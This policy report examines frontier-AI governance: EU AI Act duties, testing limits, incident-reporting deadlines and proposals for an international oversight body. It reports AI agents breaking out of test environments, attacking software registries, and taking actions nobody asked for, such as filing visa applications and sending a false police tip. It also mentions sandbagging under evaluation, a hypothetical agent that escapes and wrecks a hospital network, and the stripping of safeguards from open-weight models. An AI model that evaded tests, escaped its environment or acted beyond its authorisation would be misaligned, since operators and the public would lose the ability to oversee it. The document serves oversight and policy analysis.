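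Apollo Research argues that the Act can cover a frontier company's internal use of its own models. Staff normally use a model as part of a larger system with tools and permissions. Under a recital in the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Apollo accepts that Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research.

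This is a reasonable reading, but a company would have good arguments against it. A recital explains the law and cannot create a duty by itself. The Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use *in the Union*, so a model used only by staff in San Francisco may fall outside it. The company could also argue that a model that helps design the next one is doing scientific research, although a court might doubt that this is its sole purpose.

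The Code is clearer about timing. Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a certain amount of training computation. They must complete a full assessment, normally with outside evaluators, before putting the model on the market. Bad results in the lighter tests can lead to a full assessment earlier, but the company decides whether they are bad enough. If a developer keeps its most capable model for internal use, that model may therefore get less outside scrutiny than a weaker one it sells, even though it may have wider access to the company's systems.

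### Open-weight models without their safeguards

Open-weight models cause the opposite problem, because anyone can test them but nobody can recall them once people have downloaded the weights. Those people can also remove the safeguards through abliteration or fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). The developer's shutdown promise has no effect on the downloaded copies. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but that would not delete the copies either.

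Someone who removes a model's safeguards may not have a provider's duties either. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and abliteration needs far less.

The decision to release the weights is the last point at which the developer has real control. The Code requires safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. A safeguard that works well behind a developer's own interface may therefore be inadequate for a model that anyone can download.

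Evaluators can also test a version with the safeguards removed. If that version gives substantial help with a biological weapon, the company should assume that some users of the open model will get the same help. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, or offer the model only through its own interface at first. If neither made the risk acceptable, the company could not publish the weights under the Code. Stricter testing before release is justified, although critics fear that such limits would deprive researchers and small companies of useful models. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot fix a mistake as it could in a hosted model.

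### What tests cannot establish

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but passing them does not prove that it is safe. Evaluators try only a small share of the situations that a model will meet, and somebody may later find a better way of drawing out its abilities. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and one that behaves well only under observation could pass every test before release. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

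The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, three in 141,006 runs, illustrate both problems. If every run carried the same chance of an incident, an evaluator who did 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of seeing none, and would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The real odds depend on the set-up, but few outside evaluators have the time or computing power to test on that scale.

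In reply to the worry about deception, Anthropic said it had found no attempt at concealment. This is somewhat reassuring, because the models were not pretending to be safe. But the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the result suggests that a model's belief about whether it is being tested can affect how it acts. That belief probably made the models behave worse here, although in another test it could make them behave better and give evaluators a misleadingly good result.

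The Code already covers much of this. Signatories must use up-to-date methods to reduce the risk of deception during tests, and must show that their results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test environment. They must keep monitoring models after release. They must also report the limitations of their safeguards, including the risk that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect.

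These precautions make tests more informative, but a good result still does not prove safety. Passing a set of tests would not meet the standard of strong evidence that Sam Altman proposed to the Security Council, especially if the developer chose the tests. The Code's safety margin is meant to allow for what the tests miss, but each signatory decides how large it should be.

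## Incident reporting and early warning

Because tests cannot find every danger before release, governments also want to learn from failures as they happen. In the Call, leaders ask for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". In Paris, governments and companies committed in general terms to reporting and early warning. Before participants can share reports, they have to agree on what counts as an incident.

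### Incidents, near misses and warning signs

If an AI agent in a test begins looking for ways out of its closed environment, that is a *warning sign*, because nothing has gone wrong but harm has become more likely. If the agent gets out and an engineer cuts its connection in time, that is a *near miss*, which the safety chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. If the agent goes on to disable a power station, that is an *incident*.

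The AI Act defines a *serious incident* by its harm. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that industry has complained about this.

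Other definitions are broader. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that focuses on what the AI did rather than the damage. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a "control incident" occurs when an agent compromises its operator's safeguards by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take, even if nobody outside the company is affected. For example, one of Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice form failed to load. That looks like a control incident, but it caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act.

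These differences make it hard for governments to compare incident data. If one country counts escapes and another counts injuries, nobody can add up their figures or tell whether a rise in one of them is a global trend. This problem has already arisen with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU, but Californian officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight escalation criteria on ten incidents, ranging from cyberattacks to psychological harm, and found that the criteria worked only if clear definitions, among other things, were already in place.

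### The OECD's common format

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has the most developed proposal for a shared format. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, argue that countries should agree on a format before they set up their reporting schemes, because changing the schemes later would be expensive. They narrowed 88 possible criteria from four existing sources to 29, such as the type of harm and the sector where it occurred. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

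The OECD defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm, and an *AI hazard* as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Its definition of an incident is broader than the AI Act's because it includes any injury and any disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the disruption is brief and easy to repair. It also explicitly covers development, while the EU's lawyers are still arguing about whether the AI Act's definition does.

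The framework has no legal force. A report needs the seven "mandatory" fields to be complete, but no company has to file one. The OECD offers the framework as a complement to national rules, and governments can adopt all or part of it. It could still enter EU practice, because the European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that it sought to align with the framework wherever possible. That guidance covers Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems, but not the separate duty for frontier models.

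### What the signatories agreed to share

The signatories of the Paris text, published by the Government of the Netherlands, recognise the value of efforts to "align on incident classification" but never mention the OECD framework. They call rapid alert systems "essential" but do not promise to build one by a certain date. The rest of the incident clause is just as weak, and the signatories treat a new cooperation mechanism only as something to explore.

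The general commitment to information sharing still gives governments a basis for asking one another for reports. A working alert system would also need someone to receive alerts at any hour, a rule for deciding which are urgent, and a list of the people who must be told. The signatories want to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. This makes sense for a software flaw that an agent has exploited, since national cybersecurity teams already exchange such warnings, but it would help less in explaining why the model misbehaved.

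The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an existing agreement among developers to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, supports timely notification of "the right sets of actors". These may include rival developers, since their agents could fail in the same way. But an alert is only useful to someone who can respond, and The Future Society (2026), a policy group, judges that preparedness for severe AI risks remains inadequate.

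The Call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, lists the request under transparency but does not specify whether governments should exchange confidential incident reports or publish them. The Commission is well placed to act on the request because its president signed the Call and its AI Office receives developers' reports.

The firmest Paris promise in this area is that governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers, who need only have reasonable grounds for their concerns. Finland, France and the Netherlands already had to provide something similar under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which also applies to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who report breaches of the law. The Paris promise could also help an engineer who believes a model is dangerous but cannot point to a rule the company has broken.

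The Code also deals with retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and legal action, against staff who take reasonable concerns to the authorities. But this is the last item in a list joined by "and/or", which also includes measures such as reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year, so a company might argue that it can choose among them.

### The duty in the AI Act and the deadlines in the Code

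Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must also report possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act gives no number of days, but the Code does:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
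|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code allows exceptions only in "exceptional circumstances". A company has longer to report a death than a disruption such as a power cut, probably because a disruption can spread while officials wait, whereas it often takes time to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

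The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses can come later. If the company does not know something yet, it must say so in the report. It then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

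The legal basis for the five-day deadline is uncertain, because cybersecurity breaches are not among the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count such breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines are not binding. They say the Act arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Code does not settle the dispute, because it defers to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict.

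American rules have the same weakness. Fischer and Presta report that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states use essentially the same narrow definition, and no breakout so far has clearly met it.

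### An invented case: an agent in a hospital's network

In a hypothetical case, an American developer that has signed both the Code and the Paris Declaration tests an agent. The agent is built on a model that the developer already sells in the EU, so the exclusion for work before release is less of an obstacle. The agent breaks into the network of a large Dutch hospital, which would probably count as critical infrastructure.

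| Date | What happens | What the developer owes the AI Office under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent leaves its test environment and logs in to the hospital's network with a stolen password. Nobody notices. | Nothing yet |
| 5 March | An engineer finds the login in the agent's records and stops the test. | A first report on the cybersecurity breach by 10 March |
| 7 March | The hospital tells the developer that the agent has destroyed patient records and their backups. Wards close. | A first report on the disruption by 9 March |
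| 9 March | The developer sends one report covering both. | The initial deadlines are met |
| 14 March | A patient dies after a delayed operation, and the developer hears the same day. | A report on the death by 24 March |
| 6 April | The developer is still working on a remedy. | An update, four weeks after the first report |
| 30 April | The developer has done what it can to repair the damage and has reduced the risk of a repeat. | A final report by 29 June |

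In its 9 March report, the developer would describe the stolen password, the lost records and the wards that closed. It might recommend that the authorities warn other hospitals that use the same software. It could wait until a later report to explain why the agent broke out.

Only the duty to report without undue delay is binding. A developer that had not signed the Code would have no fixed deadlines, although the Commission could use the Code's deadlines as a guide to whether a delay was undue. The hospital would have its own duties, including notifying the data-protection authority within 72 hours if the breach put patients at risk.

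The reporting duty would be less clear if the agent had entered the network without damaging anything. The developer would probably still have to report the incident if the agent had read patients' files, because data-protection law protects a fundamental right. If the agent had read only harmless information, such as the cafeteria menu, the Act's list of harms would arguably not cover the incident.

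Under the Paris Declaration, the Dutch government would be expected to warn the other signatory governments, such as those of Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom. Those governments would need to know how the agent got in, how to recognise it and whether other copies might still be active, but not patients' names or the full technical analysis. The developer would also be expected to inform governments and other AI companies. But the information need only be "timely", so a government that waited three weeks would not have missed a deadline.

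The AI Office would have the most detailed account of the incident, but the Commission did not sign the Paris Declaration. The AI Act also requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Norway might therefore get a warning sooner from the Dutch cybersecurity authorities than from the AI Office.

If the engineer had cut the connection on 1 March before the agent logged in, this would have been a near miss. The Code would not require a separate report, only that the developer mention it if it seemed connected to a later serious incident. Under the US guidance it could count as a control incident, since the agent had already broken out. The Paris signatories could share it as one of their "precursor signals of serious harm". GovAI wants the law to require reporting of near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

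### Objections to reporting

A detailed report can help an attacker. If the developer in the example published the hospital's weakness on 9 March, criminals could exploit it at other hospitals that hadn't yet fixed it. This risk justifies controlling who gets a report and when, but it is a weak reason not to file one. Under the Code, developers send reports to authorities rather than the public, and other companies can often learn what they need from a shorter version. However, a regulator that collects descriptions of unfixed weaknesses becomes a target itself.

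Companies also fear that candid reports will be used against them. Hoefer observes that an honest account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack and then faced formal questions about it, which may not reassure other developers.

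IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour that would shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI would try out such arrangements first. The Paris signatories did not promise a safe harbour. Any safe harbour would have to be narrow, or a developer could cause serious harm and protect itself by reporting it. It could stop a court from using the report as evidence without excusing the conduct that the report describes.

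The hardest objection to answer is that developers cannot report incidents they miss and may not report all those they notice. In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report with the AI Office. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company did not detect it until late September, so the time allowed for reporting under the Code would not have started until then.

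The Code partly remedies this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models were involved in serious incidents. Signatories must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents, either to the company or directly to the authorities. These measures would help once the hospital in the example had noticed an intruder, but not if the agent had left no visible damage.

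Supporters of reporting often cite aviation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, credits much of aviation's safety record to the industry's systematic study of past accidents, but acknowledges that AI differs in important ways. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" group as aviation and nuclear power and calls for a legally mandated regime. But a plane crash is hard to miss and investigators know whose plane it was, whereas a hospital that finds an unknown AI agent in its network may not know which company built it.

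GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer and rules on which data developers must preserve. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's reporting rules do not require.

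## Proposals for an international oversight body

The AI Office can investigate a developer only under EU law, and the UN Scientific Panel cannot demand a company's records. The Call asks UN member states to explore creating an institution with wider reach that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The idea predates the Call and came partly from industry. In spring 2023, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people (Klein and Patrick 2024). In June 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, Gizmodo reported. Opposition from these two companies therefore probably doesn't explain why the Paris Declaration omits the idea, although a company can support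 a watchdog in principle and still resist a particular one.

### What each function would need

An international body could most easily start by setting standards. It would need perhaps a few dozen specialists who could turn "test for loss of control" into a procedure that two laboratories would carry out in the same way. They would need incident reports and past test results, but rarely a model's weights. The body would not need legal powers over companies, because each government could write the standards into its own law, though a government could also ignore them.

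Verification requires much more. In a brief on frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) defined it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Inspectors would need to understand chips, data centres and AI training, and have access to all three. A company in California has no duty to admit a foreign inspector, so the United States would have to create that duty by treaty or domestic law. The Call does not specify who would do the checking. An institution that "enables" verification could send its own inspectors or supply the methods for states to check one another.

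Before states can meet about a model, someone has to learn that it has crossed the threshold. Developers would have to report high test scores within days, even for unreleased models. The head of the institution would also need the power to call a meeting without the consent of the developer's home country, which could otherwise keep its own company off the agenda. The Call does not specify what states should do once they have met.

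### Capability thresholds and computing thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, measured by an agreed test, at which someone must respond. A computing threshold, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations, is an amount of computation used to train a model.

A computing threshold and a capability threshold can give different results for the same model. Suppose states agree to meet when a model can break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network, without human help, in at least five attempts out of ten. A developer trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the AI Act's threshold. In March the model succeeds in two attempts out of ten. By September the developer has given it better software tools and more time for each attempt, and it succeeds in seven. Governments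 should already be meeting under the capability threshold, but the model is still below the computing threshold because its training computation has not changed.

A developer can work out how much computation a training run will use before it starts, which helps regulators. But computation is only a proxy for danger. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for cases where a rule's proxies stop working as its drafters intended, and gives computing thresholds as one example.

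Capability scores can also mislead, sometimes by chance. If the threshold is five successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% would still reach it in about 37% of tests, so states could meet over a lucky result. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, the chance of such a false alarm falls to about 3%, but the test costs ten times as much. Sandbagging causes the opposite error, because a model that deliberately underperforms would stay below the threshold.

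A workable rule would probably use computation to decide which models need testing and capability to decide what happens next. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer laws that cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. An international body could monitor a short list of companies fairly easily, and its oversight would include their unreleased models. However, it might overlook a small company that found a cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

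Any international slowdown would also need a capability threshold. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Without an agreed test for that level, nobody could tell whether a company had broken the rule.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has put forward the most prominent government proposal. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said it would make sense to have a global "technology stability" body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, raised AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and discussed the proposed body with G7 counterparts four days later, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI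 safety organization* (2026). Solomon said the body would evaluate models before their release.

This goes further than the Call, whose signatories ask companies to arrange the testing. But Solomon's September outline did not cover who would carry out the evaluations, how the board would get access to an unreleased model, or whether a bad result would stop the release. The board would be only an adviser unless a bad result could stop a release. For that, governments would have to give it a power over American companies that the Commission uses only after a model is released and only in the EU.

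Canada's ambitions have also varied. The day after the G7 talks, Solomon said that Canada was "absolutely advocating" regulation alongside its partners, but suggested that it was not taking a leading role internationally (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). By 3 December he sounded more urgent, telling reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

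### Designs by lawyers and researchers

Outside government, several writers have gone into more legal detail. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An advantage of process rules is that an auditor can establish from records whether a developer ran a required test before it continued training, even when experts disagree about how dangerous the resulting model is. The drawback is that a developer can follow every rule and still build a dangerous model.

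*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and outlines one of its own. Developers above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of the existing AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Relying on existing institutes would save years of recruitment, but it would also give a national institute the awkward job of halting development at its own country's leading company.

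The most restrictive proposal is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which argues that the situation is already out of hand and opposes waiting for clearer evidence. It would create an international agency with the power to monitor AI chips. Under *Article VII*, the agency could use different methods at different sites, with the closest monitoring at large data centres that developers had previously used to train frontier models. The draft allows less invasive checks at sensitive sites because intelligence agencies and armed forces might refuse any inspection of theirs. This concession might persuade more states to join, but it would also show governments where they could hide a forbidden training run.

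### The IAEA and the Financial Stability Board as models

Most proposals borrow from one of two existing institutions, which work very differently.

| | IAEA | Financial Stability Board | Technology Stability Board, as outlined in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty | Charter that creates no legal duties | Undecided |
| Main method | Inspectors count and measure nuclear material | Members review how others apply agreed standards | Evaluation of models before release |
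| How it reaches companies | Through states that have accepted inspections | Through national financial regulators | Undecided |
| Response to a breach | Can report a state to the UN Security Council | Publicity and pressure from other members | Undecided |

The IAEA's inspections show that states will sometimes let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites. But those inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, physical and detectable with instruments. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy without removing the original. Chips are more like nuclear material because inspectors can count them, although the same chip can train a frontier model or run a hospital's image software.

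The politics of nuclear and AI inspections also differ. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers volunteer some of their civilian sites. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, the countries most able to refuse inspections.

The nuclear system also took decades to build. According to the notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states agreed on the IAEA in 1956, the NPT dates from 1970, and the START treaty on cutting arsenals followed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiations. An "IAEA for AI" would be only the inspectorate, and states would still have to agree separately on what it should inspect for.

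The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a more realistic model for a body that needs to start quickly. G20 leaders set it up in 2009, within months of the worst of the financial crisis, and no parliament had to ratify a treaty. Its members include the United States, China and the EU. Mark Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018 and knows how much it can achieve through persuasion.

Persuasion works at the Financial Stability Board (FSB) because its members already supervise banks and can enforce at home the standards they agree on. Few countries have an AI regulator with comparable powers, and the US administration relies mainly on voluntary pledges. The main job that Solomon described for the new board is testing products before release, which the FSB does not do for banks. Carney's comparison therefore fits a body that coordinates regulators better than one that tests products.

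### What inspectors could verify today

| Object | What outsiders can check now | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, physical counts | Smuggled chips; what a chip is computing |
| Data centres | Location, size and electricity use, partly from satellite images | Small or scattered sites; the purpose of the work |
| Training runs | Total chip time, power records, logs read on site | Falsified logs; whether the run is building a dangerous ability |
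| Evaluation results | Whether a repeat test on the same model gives a similar score | Abilities that the test did not draw out; undeclared models |

Counting a site's chips is useful because their number limits how much training the site can do. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, can perform 10^19 operations a second in total. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore take at least a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more typical 40% of full speed, it would take 29 days, so an inspector who came every two months could miss the entire run. A site with 100 such chips would need more than three years even at full speed, so inspectors could safely give it less attention.

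In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes building on this kind of accounting by having data centres report how customers use their chips. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, developed from today's export controls, would limit the spread of advanced chips.

Chip accounting reveals much less about what a computation is for. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty that would ban large-scale training, acknowledges that benign and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart. Devices inside the chips might one day provide reliable remote reports of how the chips are used, but *Article VII* accepts that this technology is not yet mature.

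AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait to begin an international slowdown. Its "Whole-Lab Inspection" proposal would place American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This should work well at known laboratories, because it would be difficult to hide a major project from people who can read the staff's messages. It would help less with a secret laboratory, which would have no inspectors.

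### The case for a body and the objections to it

The argument for an international body depends on five premises:

1. The harm crosses borders, so national rules are not enough.
2. Governments will not restrain their own developers for long unless rivals do the same.
3. Governments can verify one another's restraint.
4. A permanent body could act in time.
5. It would act for all its members.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the claim about borders, and Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that no individual country could contain the risks, according to Xinhua. But a government can accept this and still refuse to join an oversight body. The day before Bengio spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, The Canadian Press reported. An inspectorate without the United States could not enter most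 of the leading AI laboratories. An American refusal would weaken standards less, because other governments could apply them to any model sold in their markets.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, observes that countries might refuse to regulate their companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts therefore favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and mutual constraint. Such a deal needs a forum that both the United States and China accept. The United States resists using the UN, which China prefers, and China does not belong to the G7. The G20 includes both countries, which makes it the most plausible compromise.

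Lifland and colleagues doubt that the United States has to wait for China. They argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse methods to steal. They would start with domestic rules and then try to extend them abroad. Their argument weakens as Chinese developers rely less on American advances and make more of their own.

The technical obstacles to verification may be easier to overcome than the fear of losing secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can hinge on whether states can verify it. Ideally, a state could prove that it was following the rules while keeping its most important secrets. Whole-Lab Inspection makes this difficult, because a Chinese inspector who could read Anthropic's code might learn the methods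 that give the company its lead. American inspectors in China would raise the same fear. Governments could begin with chip counts and electricity records, which reveal far less, and keep full inspections for a crisis serious enough to make the loss of secrets seem acceptable.

Treaty negotiations usually take years, so a threshold written into the text could be obsolete before the treaty took effect. A treaty could let a technical committee update the threshold, but a government that had bargained hard over it might not want to delegate that power. These problems favour a body that begins without a treaty, by setting standards and calling meetings, and acquires inspectors later if states agree.

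The last premise may be the most doubtful. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers rather than regulators increasingly set the standards for judging their own AI systems. An international body would draw on the same small pool of experts, many of whom work for those providers or hope to. Public funding and a ban on staff moving straight from the body to a developer would help, but would also shrink the pool.

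States could capture the body as well. A national regulator might under-report training runs by its country's leading AI company, or a few powerful members might use safety rules to keep newcomers out. Bengio named the concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. An agency that decided who could build the most capable models would hold a good deal of that power. If the G7 alone founded the agency, other governments would have reason to suspect that it was meant to protect the G7's lead in AI.

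### The EU's search for an agreement

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to the Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The EU has also warned that fierce competition is leading developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing.

The G7 is the easiest forum for talks because it is small and the EU takes part. At a closed-door lunch during its June summit, attended by Trump, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada was in favour but that the lunch produced nothing binding. Such an alliance might suit the US government better than a UN agency, though it would leave Europe following American rules that did not cover China.

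The group's digital and technology ministers discussed the subject again online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair issued a statement on frontier AI safety that mentioned a high-level group of experts as an option. An expert group would be far weaker than a board that tests models, but it could still agree on definitions and test methods, which any later institution would need.

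The EU has a seat in the G20 and a sympathetic host in Britain, whose prime minister wants to broker an agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. Because the G20 works by consensus, either country could reduce the result to general principles. The EU can reach the most countries at the UN, but November's vote on the Russian draft showed how divided they are.

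Von der Leyen sees an opportunity in the new US Congress. The Democrats who control it from January could hold hearings, fund American participation in testing networks and write safety duties into US law. They cannot make Trump join an international body, and a treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Congress may therefore help the EU more by giving the United States a regulator with real powers, because a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board would need such a regulator among its members.

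## Whether the norms are legally binding

The governments that signed the Call and the Paris Declaration almost certainly took on no new legal duties, and most of what the UN has adopted on AI is non-binding recommendations. A few changes of wording or procedure could have changed this. Unlike the governments, the companies that signed in Paris can face consequences under consumer and securities law for what they promised, even though no treaty covers those promises.

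### What turns a text into a treaty

A text can bind the states that sign it even if it is not called a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out most of the rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The test is whether the states meant to be legally bound, which judges infer from the text's wording and the circumstances in which it was drafted.

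In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued a joint communiqué to the press, saying they had "decided" that the International Court of Justice should settle their rights to the continental shelf under the Aegean Sea. Neither of them had signed or initialled it. Greece then went to the Court alone, arguing that the words "decided" and, in the French text, *doivent* ("must") expressed an obligation.

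The International Court of Justice knew of no rule that would prevent a communiqué from being a binding agreement, according to *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), its press release on the case. The judges looked at the "actual terms" of the Greek and Turkish prime ministers' communiqué and at the circumstances. Turkey had told Greece months earlier that it was willing to go to court jointly, after talks on the terms, and the judges saw no sign that it had changed its mind. The prime ministers had also brought forward another meeting of experts, which was hard to reconcile with an immediate commitment to go to court. The judges decided by 12 votes to 2 that they had no jurisdiction. *Separate Opinion of Judge Tarazi* adds that the communiqué's lack of treaty form was no reason to deny it all legal value.

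The other case began in December 1990, when the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks on a dispute over islands and sea borders. The minutes gave the Saudi king until the following May to mediate, after which "the parties" could go to the Court. Qatar went to the Court. Bahrain's minister objected that he had meant to sign only a record of a political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution he could not have signed a territorial treaty with immediate effect.

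In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments by 15 votes to 1. The judges explained that the minutes did more than summarise a discussion, because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some for immediate application. The minister had signed this text, so he could not say afterwards that he had intended something less. Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes with the UN did not matter either, because an unregistered agreement is still binding, although the parties cannot invoke it before a UN body.

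A signature and the content of the texts both help to explain the difference between the two cases. The ministers at Doha had settled what would happen next and when, while the prime ministers in Brussels had left the main step, agreeing on the question for the Court, to further talks.

### The Call and the Paris Declaration

The Call is not a treaty. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders mostly "call for" action by others, and the UN's members need only "explore" a new institution. The leaders do write that AI "must" remain under human control, but Greece relied on the same verb and lost. The note at the end also suggests that the Call is not a treaty, because it leaves the statement open for "endorsement from leaders of other countries", and treaties are joined by states rather than individual leaders.

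The request to explore an institution also does not oblige anyone to negotiate one. In 2018 the International Court of Justice considered decades of statements in which Chile had said it was willing to discuss Bolivia's access to the Pacific. The judges found, by 12 votes to 3, that Chile had never taken on a legal duty to negotiate that access.

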